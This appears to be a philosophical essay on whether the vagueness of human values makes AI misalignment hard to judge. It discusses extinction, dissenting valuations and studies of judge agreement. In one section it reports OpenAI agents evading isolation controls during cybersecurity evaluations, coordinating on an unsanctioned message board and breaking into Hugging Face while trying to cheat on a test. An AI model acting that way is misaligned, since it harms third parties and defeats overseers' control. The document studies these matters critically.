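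In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang predicted that on the present course "we are definitely going to get AI misalignment". When asked whether such systems would go wrong only in hard cases, she compared AI with well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice might be perfectly reasonable, but a child who always went along would become the person her parents wanted.

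This is a serious complaint, but it concerns who makes the choice. If two careers really are on a par, the parents' choice isn't a mistake when judged by its results. Whether a system that makes the same choice is misaligned depends on whether the value target includes people's authority over their own lives. It very plausibly does, and then taking the decision away from someone is a failure even if she ends up with a good career. But that is a reason to leave people their important choices in general, including those where one option is clearly better.

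In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) criticises Goodman and Chang for not saying which kinds of AI they mean or exactly what goes wrong if an AI system can't recognise a hard choice. Wang's argument is about agents that optimise for several objectives at once. Some of these agents add the objectives up. The planner in a self-driving car typically combines safety, comfort, progress, lane-keeping and energy use into one weighted score and picks the path that scores best, so it can compare any two paths. Other agents look for options that no alternative beats on every objective. Researchers used this method to compare hundreds of possible rules for allocating donated livers, and left the choice among the surviving rules to policymakers. But two options can both survive this test without the choice between them being hard. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece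 of cake would both survive, because the cake does better on one objective.

Wang thinks three problems follow:

- Developers can't load human values into a system as exact weights if no exact weights are correct. This would be so even if every expert agreed about which values matter.
- People may not trust a decision-maker that never finds anything hard, just as they would wonder about Sartre's student if he had chosen without a pang.
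- Data about people's choices are ambiguous. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer it, may have picked at random, or may have come to prefer it while deliberating, and the record of the choice is the same in each case.

The third problem weakens training methods that infer values from people's choices, but only for choices of this kind. Few people choose at random between keeping and losing their savings, so that choice is still evidence of what they value.

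Wang suggests a remedy but does not test it. An agent could contain several reward models, each giving the objectives slightly different but permissible weights. It would act when the models agree and treat the choice as hard when they don't. With Williams's charities, a model that gives the arts a weight of 0.4 and one that gives them 0.6 would rank the options differently, even after the small bonus. This is close to the supervaluationist's rule, with reward models in place of sharpenings. Wang takes no side on whether hard choices are vague, so a developer could use the method without settling the dispute between Broome and Chang. But someone has to decide which weights are permissible, and the agent will miss hard choices if the range is too narrow or treat easy choices as hard if it is too wide.

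Flagging a choice also leaves open what to do next. Wang doubts that handing it to a person, as Chang recommends, is always feasible, since a self-driving car may face many hard choices a minute. Choosing at random is quick but seems wrong when much is at stake. An agent might also revise its own objectives until it had a preference, as people sometimes do. Wang knows of no technique that lets AI agents do this as freely as people can, and warns that an agent that could do so might end up with objectives that differ from its users'.

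### Why parity doesn't reach clear misses

The small-improvement argument doesn't support parity between every pair of outcomes, so a developer can't use it to deny that a system missed its target by describing the worst result as merely a different kind of good. Adding a little whipped cream to the pie leaves the choice between pie and sorbet open, but a mouldy pie is worse than the sorbet, even with cream. In Williams's example, throwing the donation away scores zero on both weightings and is worse than giving it to either charity.

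Philosophers who defend exceptions to "better, worse or equal" generally include a limit of this sort. Chang's options on a par are in the same neighbourhood of value, and she says that too much leakage, such as switching between options that aren't on a par, undermines rational agency. Elizabeth Anderson thinks some goods are incomparable, but Andersson and Herlitz report that one of her conditions is that the goods not differ grossly in how well each meets its own standard. The boundary of a neighbourhood of value is no doubt vague.

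Chang's main argument that items on a par are comparable also begins with a clear case. She compares a poet with a very bad novelist, who is clearly the worse artist, and then imagines the novelist improving by small steps in one respect. Chang argues that no such step could make two comparable artists incomparable, so the two can still be compared when the novelist is good enough that neither is better and they aren't equal. Elson argues that this reasoning depends on vagueness, as a sorites does. If he is right, it fails to establish parity, but the very bad novelist is still worse than the poet.

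No two futures in the row are on a par, because the losses only accumulate. Chang herself treats drawing a line among similar cases as a matter of vagueness. In her example, someone adds perfume drop by drop to a pile of excrement, and the point at which one stops calling the smell disgusting is arbitrary.

Parity matters when someone compares futures of different kinds. Suppose the standard for an acceptable future is a decent one in which people are free, fairly healthy and not very rich. A future with more wealth but less privacy might be on a par with it. Chang would then say that this future is definitely not worse than the standard, while Broome would say that it is indeterminate whether it is worse. Both would say that a future with less of everything that makes the standard decent is worse.

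## Whether human extinction is a clear miss

F1000, the future in which AI has killed everyone, has counted as a clear miss in every argument so far. In the three-value example, it did so only because no admissible weighting gave absence of suffering half the total weight. Some philosophers would give absence of suffering all the weight, and some AI researchers would welcome a world inherited by machines. F1000 is a clear miss only if these people also condemn it, or if there is good reason to exclude their valuations.

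### The case against killing everyone

Nearly everything people value needs living people. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's list of what would vanish with humanity, which includes singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes. People disagree about how much each of these matters, but extinction would end them all, so it scores zero on these values however they are weighted. Much of the vagueness in "human values" is about weights, so extinction is an unusually safe example of a miss.

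This argument doesn't cover the values that a world without humans could satisfy. No human would suffer in it, forests and wild animals might do better, and machines might have lives worth living. Most of the dissent comes from people who care a great deal about one of these things.

Another argument doesn't depend on what the world is like afterwards. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of extinction, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. An AI system that killed everyone would cut short more than eight billion lives. Torres's "consensus view" is that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death. According to Torres, nearly everyone accepts this, including most people who want humanity to end.

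The disagreement begins at the last death. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, retells Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the two wars differed far more from each other than the smaller war differed from peace, because only the larger one destroys the whole future. Torres groups the possible views by what they imply about that last step:

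- On equivalence views, which Torres broadly shares, the badness of extinction is just the badness of the suffering and deaths, so it stops rising once everyone is dead.
- On further-loss views, such as Parfit's, it jumps, because all future people and achievements are lost as well.
- On pro-extinctionist views, it falls, because Being Extinct is better than continuing to exist.

Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, likewise finds that many people agree extinction would be very bad but disagree about why. Killing everyone would be just as clear a miss despite this disagreement. Even if extinction reduced suffering, as pro-extinctionists expect, that would not necessarily make up for eight billion deaths.

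An instantaneous extinction, without pain or warning, is harder to condemn on an equivalence view. Epicureans hold that death doesn't harm the person who dies, and an equivalence theorist who agrees with them may see nothing bad in such an extinction. But by the same reasoning, there would be nothing bad in the painless murder of a hermit whom nobody would miss, and hardly anyone would accept that as a reading of human values.

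### What "extinction" leaves open

"Extinction" also has borderline cases. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe could cause extinction without killing everyone if the survivors couldn't sustain themselves or reproduce. Torres reports that the smallest viable population may be as low as 150 people or as high as 40,000. Suppose an AI system kills all but 20,000 people. It may be unclear for generations whether humanity has gone extinct, but the system has killed more than 99.999 per cent of the people alive, which is a clear miss whether or not it counts as extinction.

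"Human" is ambiguous too. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use "humanity" in many ways and don't seem to agree on what it means. Most people mean *Homo sapiens*. Torres quotes Nick Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an AI system that had killed every member of our species. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological. In *Discussion Thread*, an online debate about existential risk, one commenter complained that, because of a footnote, an AI takeover that wiped out biological humans wouldn't count as extinction as long as the AI continued to exist.

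*AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of the phrase. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. In final extinction, it also leaves no successors. In normative extinction, there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. An AI system that killed everyone and then spent eternity making paperclips would cause terminal and normative extinction but not final extinction, because the AI would be a successor.

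Labels for kinds of extinction aren't fixed. In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres uses "terminal" only for cases without successors and "phyletic" for cases in which *Homo sapiens* turns into a new species. Two people who both oppose "human extinction" may therefore want opposite things if one hopes to preserve our species and the other hopes to replace it. The description of F1000 avoids this problem because it specifies that AI has killed everyone and leaves open what comes afterwards.

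### Four ways for humanity to end

The four endings below differ in what happens to the people alive at the time and in what comes after them. The verdicts are those a supervaluationist would give.

| How humanity ends | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Clear miss, unless some dissenting valuation is admissible |
| People freely stop having children | Borderline |
| People gradually become another species | Borderline, with clear cases on either side |
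| Digital minds replace people without killing anyone | Depends on whether the minds are conscious and whether people agreed |

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it would be wrong for everyone to choose not to have children. Henry Sidgwick called this "the greatest of conceivable crimes", while Jan Narveson holds that nobody has a duty to keep humanity going. Both views are recognisable interpretations of human values.

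An AI system's involvement can change whether extinction counts as a clear miss. Torres imagines a superintelligent system that convinces everyone that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. If the system relied on good arguments, the case is no different from the one Narveson and Sidgwick disagree about. If it used trickery, it took the decision away from everyone, which is a strong reason to call the outcome a miss. There is no sharp line between persuasion and manipulation, so some of these cases will be borderline too. But a system that secretly sterilised the whole population would clearly be misaligned, even though it killed nobody.

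Torres describes a gradual change in which people edit their genes, connect their brains to the internet and stop ageing, until the last unmodified humans die out. No generation is the first that clearly isn't *Homo sapiens*. But what the successors keep matters more. If they still love their children and make music, many people would call the change progress, though anyone who values the species for its own sake would regret it. Almost nobody would call it progress if the successors felt nothing.

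Whether digital minds are conscious may be unknown rather than vague. Torres asks readers to imagine a copy of our world in which everyone behaves as people do now but nobody has any experiences. Many of the writers Torres criticises would call that world worthless. If people handed over the Earth because they wrongly believed their successors could feel, the outcome would look like a clear miss. If the successors did feel and flourish, and people chose to let them take over, the outcome would be borderline.

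### What surveys have found

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. Their main experiments put Parfit's comparison to 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers then asked those who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone's death worst which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. They classed participants who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

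| Version of the question | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants eventually live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The Americans' answers about sterility did not differ significantly from their answers to the basic question. But a few added sentences could change many people's answers, and the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) concludes that ordinary people's views on the badness of extinction "may be relatively unstable". The unstable answers in the table were about how much worse it is for everyone to die than for most people to die, and a person can change her mind about that and still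 regard both catastrophes as misses.

The rankings are more relevant to F1000. In the basic version, 83 per cent of the British participants, 88 per cent of the Americans and 66 per cent of the students ranked no catastrophe as best and everyone's death as worst. The others may have misread the task, or thought surviving in the ruins would be worse than everyone dying.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked about extinction within roughly the next century and gave participants a third option, "neither good nor bad". They surveyed 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent called extinction bad, 6 to 10 per cent called it good, and between a fifth and just over a quarter chose neither. Participants thought extinction would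 be worse if it were painful, but on average they considered it bad even without suffering.

Judging by these figures, people agree much less about whether extinction would be bad than one would expect them to agree about whether a million grains make a heap. The figures are also limited evidence about misalignment. The samples were small and came from online panels, and the question was about extinction in general and didn't mention an AI system that kills people. Most participants pictured a catastrophe with great suffering, so it's unlikely that everyone who answered "neither" had a gentle ending in mind. But someone can think that the absence of humanity would be neither good nor bad and still object strongly to being killed. Moreover, Coleman and colleagues asked whether extinction would be good or bad, which is a different question from whether it would meet human values.

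### People who would welcome a world without us

The philosopher David Benatar defends anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. His argument rests on an asymmetry between existing and never existing. For someone who exists, pleasure is good and pain is bad. For someone who never exists, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure isn't bad, because nobody misses it. On this view, never existing has an advantage over existing and no drawback, so it would be better if humanity came to an end.

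Benatar still rejects an AI that kills everyone. He distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, brought about by people choosing not to have children. He allows that the last generations might be justified in having a few children to make the final people's lives less miserable. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants people to disappear for the sake of the environment, also rules out any method that would cause suffering or cut lives short. Torres names the Gaia Liberation Front, which called for engineered pathogens to wipe out humanity, as a rare exception.

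Strict negative utilitarians judge outcomes only by how little suffering they contain, so they can't rank any world above an empty one. Simon Knutsson, whose moral view centres on reducing suffering, calls an empty world "the best possible world", though he wouldn't call it good. The strict view can also justify the killing, since an AI system that killed everyone painlessly would add no suffering and would prevent all future human suffering. Even a painful extinction might prevent more suffering than it caused. People who care most about suffering can avoid this conclusion by holding that killing is wrong whatever it prevents, but then they no longer judge outcomes by suffering alone.

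Others would welcome AI successors. The roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully predicted that machines would replace humanity. The philosopher Derek Shiller offered a speculative argument that humanity should make way for artificial creatures with better lives, provided that the sacrifice was comparatively small. Mass killing would not meet that condition. Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

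Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, once asked an audience to imagine that AIs take over and kill everyone, and then asked, "is it so bad?" In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why he thinks succession to AI, or to humans augmented with AI, is inevitable: there is no consensus about how to run the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at human-level intelligence, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power.

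These are predictions, and Sutton granted that the result could be good or bad. He was optimistic because he thinks humanity is starting a new stage of the universe, in which minds are designed, whereas living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. He said that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human too, and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a generation of them. Sutton later said that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, and called this "a very important point". That condition is hard to reconcile with his earlier question, because an AI that killed everyone would plainly violate it.

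Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer such views in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also care about minds unlike ours, including artificial ones, and want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They call a future locked forever into the values of today's humans dystopian. But they describe killing everyone who stands in the way of a better future as "supervillain behavior".

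They also doubt that the successors would be worth having. A superintelligence might not be conscious, and even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares tells a story about an AI system that burns humanity for fuel and covers galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches. Sutton could reject this prediction, but he would still have to answer the moral part of their reply, that even wonderful successors wouldn't make it acceptable to kill the people who came before them. Welcoming new minds also doesn't require accepting the killing, because people can delay superintelligence and build it more carefully later.

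### A reading, a rival or a mistake

Suppose a dissenter's valuation is an admissible sharpening of "human values". Voluntary childlessness is then borderline, because it is a hit on Benatar's valuation and a miss on further-loss views. F1000 is a miss on both. Strict negative utilitarianism is a more serious problem for the claim that F1000 is a clear miss, because it can make F1000 a hit.

Excluding it on the ground that an admissible sharpening must keep the clear cases would be circular here, since the question is whether F1000 is a clear case. A better test is what the valuation implies about cases unrelated to extinction. Take the hermit again, and suppose that she enjoys her life apart from an occasional headache. Strict negative utilitarianism implies that killing her painlessly makes the world better, because it prevents the headaches. A valuation with this implication conflicts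 with the ban on murder, which is about as central to human values as anything. The view that one may kill people whenever better minds could use their resources fails the same test, since it would let a rich and happy family kill its neighbours for their land.

If someone still insisted on admitting these valuations, F1000 would be borderline, at least if the killing were painless, and so would many ordinary murders. An AI system that kept everyone alive in endless torment would still produce a clear miss, because negative utilitarians would condemn it at least as strongly as anyone else.

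Most dissenters, though, seem to be proposing a rival target. Benatar knows that most people want humanity to continue, and he thinks they are wrong. Sutton asks his listeners to "step aside from being a human" and take the universe's point of view. Neither is telling people what "human values" means. If an archer hits the wrong target, a spectator who prefers that target may applaud, but the archer has still missed the one she was aiming at. On this answer, F1000 is a clear miss and the system that caused it is misaligned with human values. The dissenter can still say that some misses are welcome, and answering that requires defending human values as well as showing that the system is misaligned.

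The dissenters are human too, so a target that covers everyone's values has to take account of theirs, but this gives them little say over F1000. Yudkowsky's proposal to act on people's extrapolated wishes requires a lot of agreement before steering humanity into one narrow future, and no future is narrower than extinction. If about 7 per cent of people think extinction would be good, and most of them would object to the killing, agreement is far below what the proposal requires.

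The remaining possibility is that somebody is mistaken, as a moral realist would say. If the value target is moral truth, vagueness may have little to do with whether humanity should continue, and Benatar might be right. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit, near the end of his life, asked whether the good in all future history would outweigh the bad, and only leaned towards "Yes". Someone who shares that uncertainty about Being Extinct can be much surer that killing everyone is wrong. They also have a practical reason to wait. If humanity survives, people can still choose to die out later, but nobody can undo extinction. On Benatar's view, waiting does harm because people go on having children who will suffer, but he doesn't think this would justify killing anyone.

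## How far people agree on which AI behaviour is wrong

Most judgements about misalignment concern smaller matters than extinction, such as whether a chatbot should have answered a question or whether an agent should have asked before spending money. If nearly all these cases were borderline, the word "misaligned" would have little practical use, even if F1000 were a clear miss. Several studies measure how often people or language models agree about such cases.

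### What would show that a case is borderline

The judge of the futures from F0 to F1000 hesitated around F400 although she had no facts left to learn. Wavering like this would be evidence of vagueness if the person reads the words in one sense and more facts don't settle the case. Researchers can test for wavering by asking someone the same question on different days. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) does this with moral choices and measures how often each participant changes her answer. But a participant may also change her answer because she was distracted or because her values changed. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out that a poor survey method can produce unstable answers from people whose preferences are stable.

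Disagreement between two judges is weaker evidence that a case is borderline, since each may be certain of her own answer, like the two readers of the religious satire, or one may have misread the case. Agreement doesn't prove that a case is clear either, because judges with the same training may all decide a borderline case the same way out of habit.

### Easy and hard moral scenarios

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 language models two sets of moral scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. In the 687 "low-ambiguity" scenarios, one action is clearly better, as when a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down or accelerate and hit him. In the 680 "high-ambiguity" scenarios, neither is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life. (The paper gives a total of 1,767,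 but the two sets add up to 1,367.) The researchers asked each question in six forms, varying the wording and the order of the options, and sampled several answers to each.

Most models favoured the common-sense action in the easy scenarios and gave divided answers in the hard ones, as one would expect if the hard scenarios were borderline. But other things also affected the results. Some of the smallest models were uncertain even in easy scenarios, in several cases because their answers changed with the wording or the order of the options. In some easy scenarios, at least seven of the 28 models strongly favoured the wrong action. Many of these scenarios were about cheating in games, such as faking a foul in basketball, and the answers give more reason to doubt the models' judgement than to think that cheating is a borderline case of wrongdoing.

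Several of the larger models had clear preferences in the hard scenarios too, typically favouring one action by about 80 to 20. GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 mostly preferred the same actions, and all four favoured refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement. If so, the agreement is evidence about the training and does not help settle whether assisted suicide is wrong.

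A model's confidence can mislead people who rely on it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss judges who ask language models how to interpret contested words, for instance whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a rule banning vehicles from a park. They warn that the reply presents one reading as an empirical fact and leaves out the rival readings that the case is about.

Scherrer and colleagues built their scenarios in a way that also helped to produce the contrast. GPT-4 wrote 1,142 easy scenarios, the researchers removed duplicates, and three annotators voted on whether one action was clearly preferable. The final set contains only the scenarios that passed the vote, so it is unsurprising that people and models agree on them. For the hard set, the researchers wrote 100 dilemmas themselves and used another model to generate 2,000 more in the same style. The two sets therefore don't show how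 often a chatbot meets a hard case in ordinary use.

### When stated principles don't decide

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, started from two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of chatbot replies, mostly with safety in mind. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o decide, for each principle separately, which reply followed it better or whether it favoured neither. This sorts the pairs into three groups:

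- In a consensus, at least one principle favours a reply and no principle favours the other. "911" is a better answer than "You should call the emergency telephone number" on any principle that distinguishes them.
- In a conflict, principles favour different replies. "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "See a doctor" does more to refer the user to experts.
- In a case of indifference, no principle favours either reply.

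Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. Conflicting principles may each be clear, as the hospital assistant's two orders were. A principle can also be indifferent between two replies without being vague, if the replies are equally good.

More surprisingly, people often went against a consensus. They did so in 28.9 per cent of the consensus pairs in Anthropic's HH dataset, and in 14 to 20 per cent of those in Peking University's PKU dataset, depending on whether they were judging helpfulness, safety or overall quality. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) prefers to call it misreading or ignoring the text of the principles.

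Both descriptions are too harsh on the annotators, who had never seen these 21 principles. Buyl and colleagues chose the list afterwards, and Anthropic had largely let its workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. A "consensus" may also mean that one principle slightly favours a reply and the other twenty favour neither. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some principles. When the researchers asked for its own preferences, it went against the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time, but its own judgements had produced that consensus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against it in 9.3 per cent of the HH pairs. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a reply fits even a single principle can take discretion.

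The figures also come from comparing pairs of replies, so they don't measure how often either reply was a failure. Two annotators may disagree about which of two refusals is more polite while agreeing that both are acceptable.

### Room for interpretation in a written specification

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for places where the spec gives poor guidance. They drew random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and used language models to write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph claiming, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve costs.

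Twelve models from four companies answered over 300,000 such requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the spread of scores. More than 70,000 requests produced wide disagreement. Three judge models then checked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. An answer failed if at least two judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for samples of 1,000 requests.

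| Requests | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Wide disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Wide disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Every request forced a trade-off, but all five models gave passing answers to about three-quarters of the random sample. All five failed on 0.7 per cent of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed least and 9.7 per cent where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues infer that wide disagreement is a sign of faults in the specification. When five different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them.

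The judges also disagreed with one another. On 5,000 answers, pairs of judges gave the same verdict between 67.5 and 76.8 per cent of the time. Their kappa was 0.42, a moderate score. Zhang and colleagues say that they checked the disagreements and that most came from different interpretations of the rules, not from oversights. Their three published examples aren't all of one kind:

- A parent asks for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge says that the resulting outline contains nothing false, while another says that leaving out well-established theories violates the demand for factual accuracy.
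- A user asks how a bank assesses loans and gets a simplified example. One judge treats it as education, and another treats it as financial advice without the required disclaimer.
- A user wants her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model refuses. One judge cites a rule that lets the assistant push back against requests that harm the user's interests. Another cites a rule that lets it transform text the user provides.

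The first two look like borderline cases of "factual" and "financial advice", because the judges saw the same answer and the same rules, and no missing fact would settle the matter. The third looks more like a conflict between rules.

Some of the disagreement may be noise in the judges. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested judge models on a simplified version of the Model Spec's 57 rules. It asked them whether a conversation broke the rules as a whole and, separately, whether it broke each rule, repeating every question five times. The judge models applied the rules inconsistently. A judge contradicts itself if it says a conversation broke one rule but not the rules as a whole, and that would be a mistake even if every rule were perfectly clear.

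### What longer rules settle

If judges disagree because the rules are too short, longer rules should reduce the disagreement. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) tests this on r/AskReddit, a Reddit forum whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. Judged by the rules' titles alone, 18.2 per cent of the moderators' decisions were ambiguous. Adding the short explanations in the forum's sidebar reduced this to 8.8 per cent, and adding the detailed wiki reduced it to 7.4 per cent. Ambiguity fell most for decisions to remove a post, from 32 to 10.2 per cent, because a removal needs a specific rule to justify it.

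A smaller test gave a similar result. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), three of the co-authors judged whether 75 items met legal requirements, such as the EU's rules on telling people they are dealing with an AI system. They then rejudged 35 contested items using a fuller statement of when each requirement applies. This time they largely agreed, with pairwise kappas of 0.73, 0.74 and 0.91.

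The short rules may still have been vague, because a longer rule can end a disagreement either by explaining what the short one already meant or by drawing a line that the short one left open. If a law defines a child as anyone under eighteen, judges will rarely disagree about who counts as a child, but the ordinary word "child" will be as vague as before. The fall in disagreement from 18.2 to 7.4 per cent therefore shows how much the moderators had settled by writing more rules, perhaps partly by sharpening words such as "spam". The remaining 7.4 per cent is what they hadn't settled.

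Longer instructions can also produce agreement on the wrong answer, so agreement does not always mean that a case is clear. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had a panel of language models sort rules by whether a program could check them automatically. Adding a decision procedure, boundary rules and worked examples to the panel's instructions reduced the share of contested cases by 30.9 percentage points for the EU AI Act and 19.6 for the rules of FINRA, which oversees American brokers. For 73 rules written for AI agents, the share stayed at 33 per cent, though about half of the contested rules were replaced by others. On the 71 cases that the longer instructions settled, the panel was right only 57.7 per cent of the time, against 49.3 per cent without them. Replacing the worked examples with eight equally correct ones settled a different set of cases, on which the panel was right 75.9 per cent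 of the time.

People don't always follow detailed rules, either. For *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), four annotators with the full written rules judged each of 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Three of the four didn't flag a request about piracy because they thought piracy isn't really a crime, which was plainly an error, since the rules covered it. But when AI models disagreed about real conversations, the researchers marked some of the cases as truly ambiguous. In one, the user wanted something "undetectable", and the rules accept requests with a "plausible lawful purpose". This may well be a borderline case of "plausible".

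### The Hugging Face intrusion

Some failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, leave little room for disagreement. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. OpenAI called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

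People disagreed about how much the case proved. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus stressed that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and that the system was only trying to cheat on a test, but he still thought the hack should be a wake-up call. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem and later traced it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Neither Marcus nor OpenAI suggested that breaking into another company's systems might have been acceptable.

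One such case doesn't show how common clear misses are, and an intrusion like this gets attention partly because it is so obviously wrong.

### How the choice of cases affects the figures

If human values are vague, judges should agree about extreme cases and disagree about those in between. The studies broadly fit this pattern, but much of it could come from the choice of test cases. Suppose that two judges always agree about clear cases and agree half the time about borderline ones. If 2 per cent of the cases in a test are borderline, the judges will agree 99 per cent of the time. If 56 per cent are borderline, they will agree 72 per cent of the time, which is the average in the study by Zhang and colleagues. That study used requests designed to make values conflict, so borderline cases could still be rare in everyday use.

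Selection can also make behaviour look clearer than it is. In *BMMS* (2026), a panel of language models selects the written obligations that a compliance test will use to score AI systems. A human annotator agreed that the obligation applied to an AI system for 76.7 per cent of a sample the panel kept and 36.7 per cent of a sample it rejected. The panel therefore chose better than chance, but it also rejected many obligations that the annotator thought applied. If it tends to reject those whose application is hardest to judge, the compliance scores will cover an unusually clear set of rules.

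Even a representative sample wouldn't settle whether the disagreement comes from vagueness. Suppose an AI agent may make "reasonable" purchases without asking, and five people judge purchases from 1 dollar to 1,000 dollars. Their exact limits are 50, 80, 120, 200 and 300 dollars. They all accept a purchase of 10 dollars and reject one of 900 dollars, but they split over one of 150 dollars. Agreement is lower for the middle amounts, as it would be if people were unsure where the limit was, although each of them is certain about every case.

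The researchers could separate the two explanations by asking each person the same questions again, with the purchases in a new random order. People with exact limits would repeat their answers, while people for whom "reasonable" is vague would change some of them, mostly near the middle of their own range. The researchers could then give them more facts, such as the user's income and past purchases. Any remaining wavering would be much better evidence of vagueness than disagreement between judges, and the span of purchases over which people wavered would roughly measure how much of this conduct is borderline.

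## Whether powerful optimisation turns near misses into clear ones

The cases that divide judges, such as a science curriculum without evolution, mostly resemble familiar situations. An AI system that searches a huge number of options for the one that scores best on its own measure may choose one unlike any familiar situation. If its measure differs slightly from human values, the result could be slightly worse than people would like, or it could be a catastrophe. Someone who expects a catastrophe can accept that "human values" is vague but argue that this hardly matters, because powerful systems will seldom produce borderline cases.

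### Yudkowsky on the fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail. He would still welcome a civilisation of strange beings. What he fears is a dull future, and he describes three minds that have nearly all of human values and still produce it:

- A mind without boredom replays a single highly optimised experience until the end of time.
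- A mind that values pleasant feelings, but not what the feelings are about, feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either.
- A mind that values everything except conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.)

He doesn't say that every omission would be this bad, only that more than one would.

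Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligent system wouldn't correct the flaw, because it would judge its goals by those same goals. A mind that doesn't get bored, for example, wouldn't object to repetition. He thinks the human appetite for novelty is a quirk of evolution, and that most systems built to maximise something would explore only as long as exploring was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found.

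Fragility is a different claim from what Yudkowsky calls *Complexity of value*, which is that an AI system's preferences would need to contain a large amount of data for it to act acceptably without further guidance from people. A telephone directory is complex but not fragile, because a wrong digit spoils only one entry, whereas a password is fragile because one wrong character makes it useless.

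### Why the tails come apart

Measures that usually agree also diverge at the extremes in ordinary life. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, points out that the players with the fastest serves on record aren't the best tennis players of their time, although a fast serve helps. He explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness.

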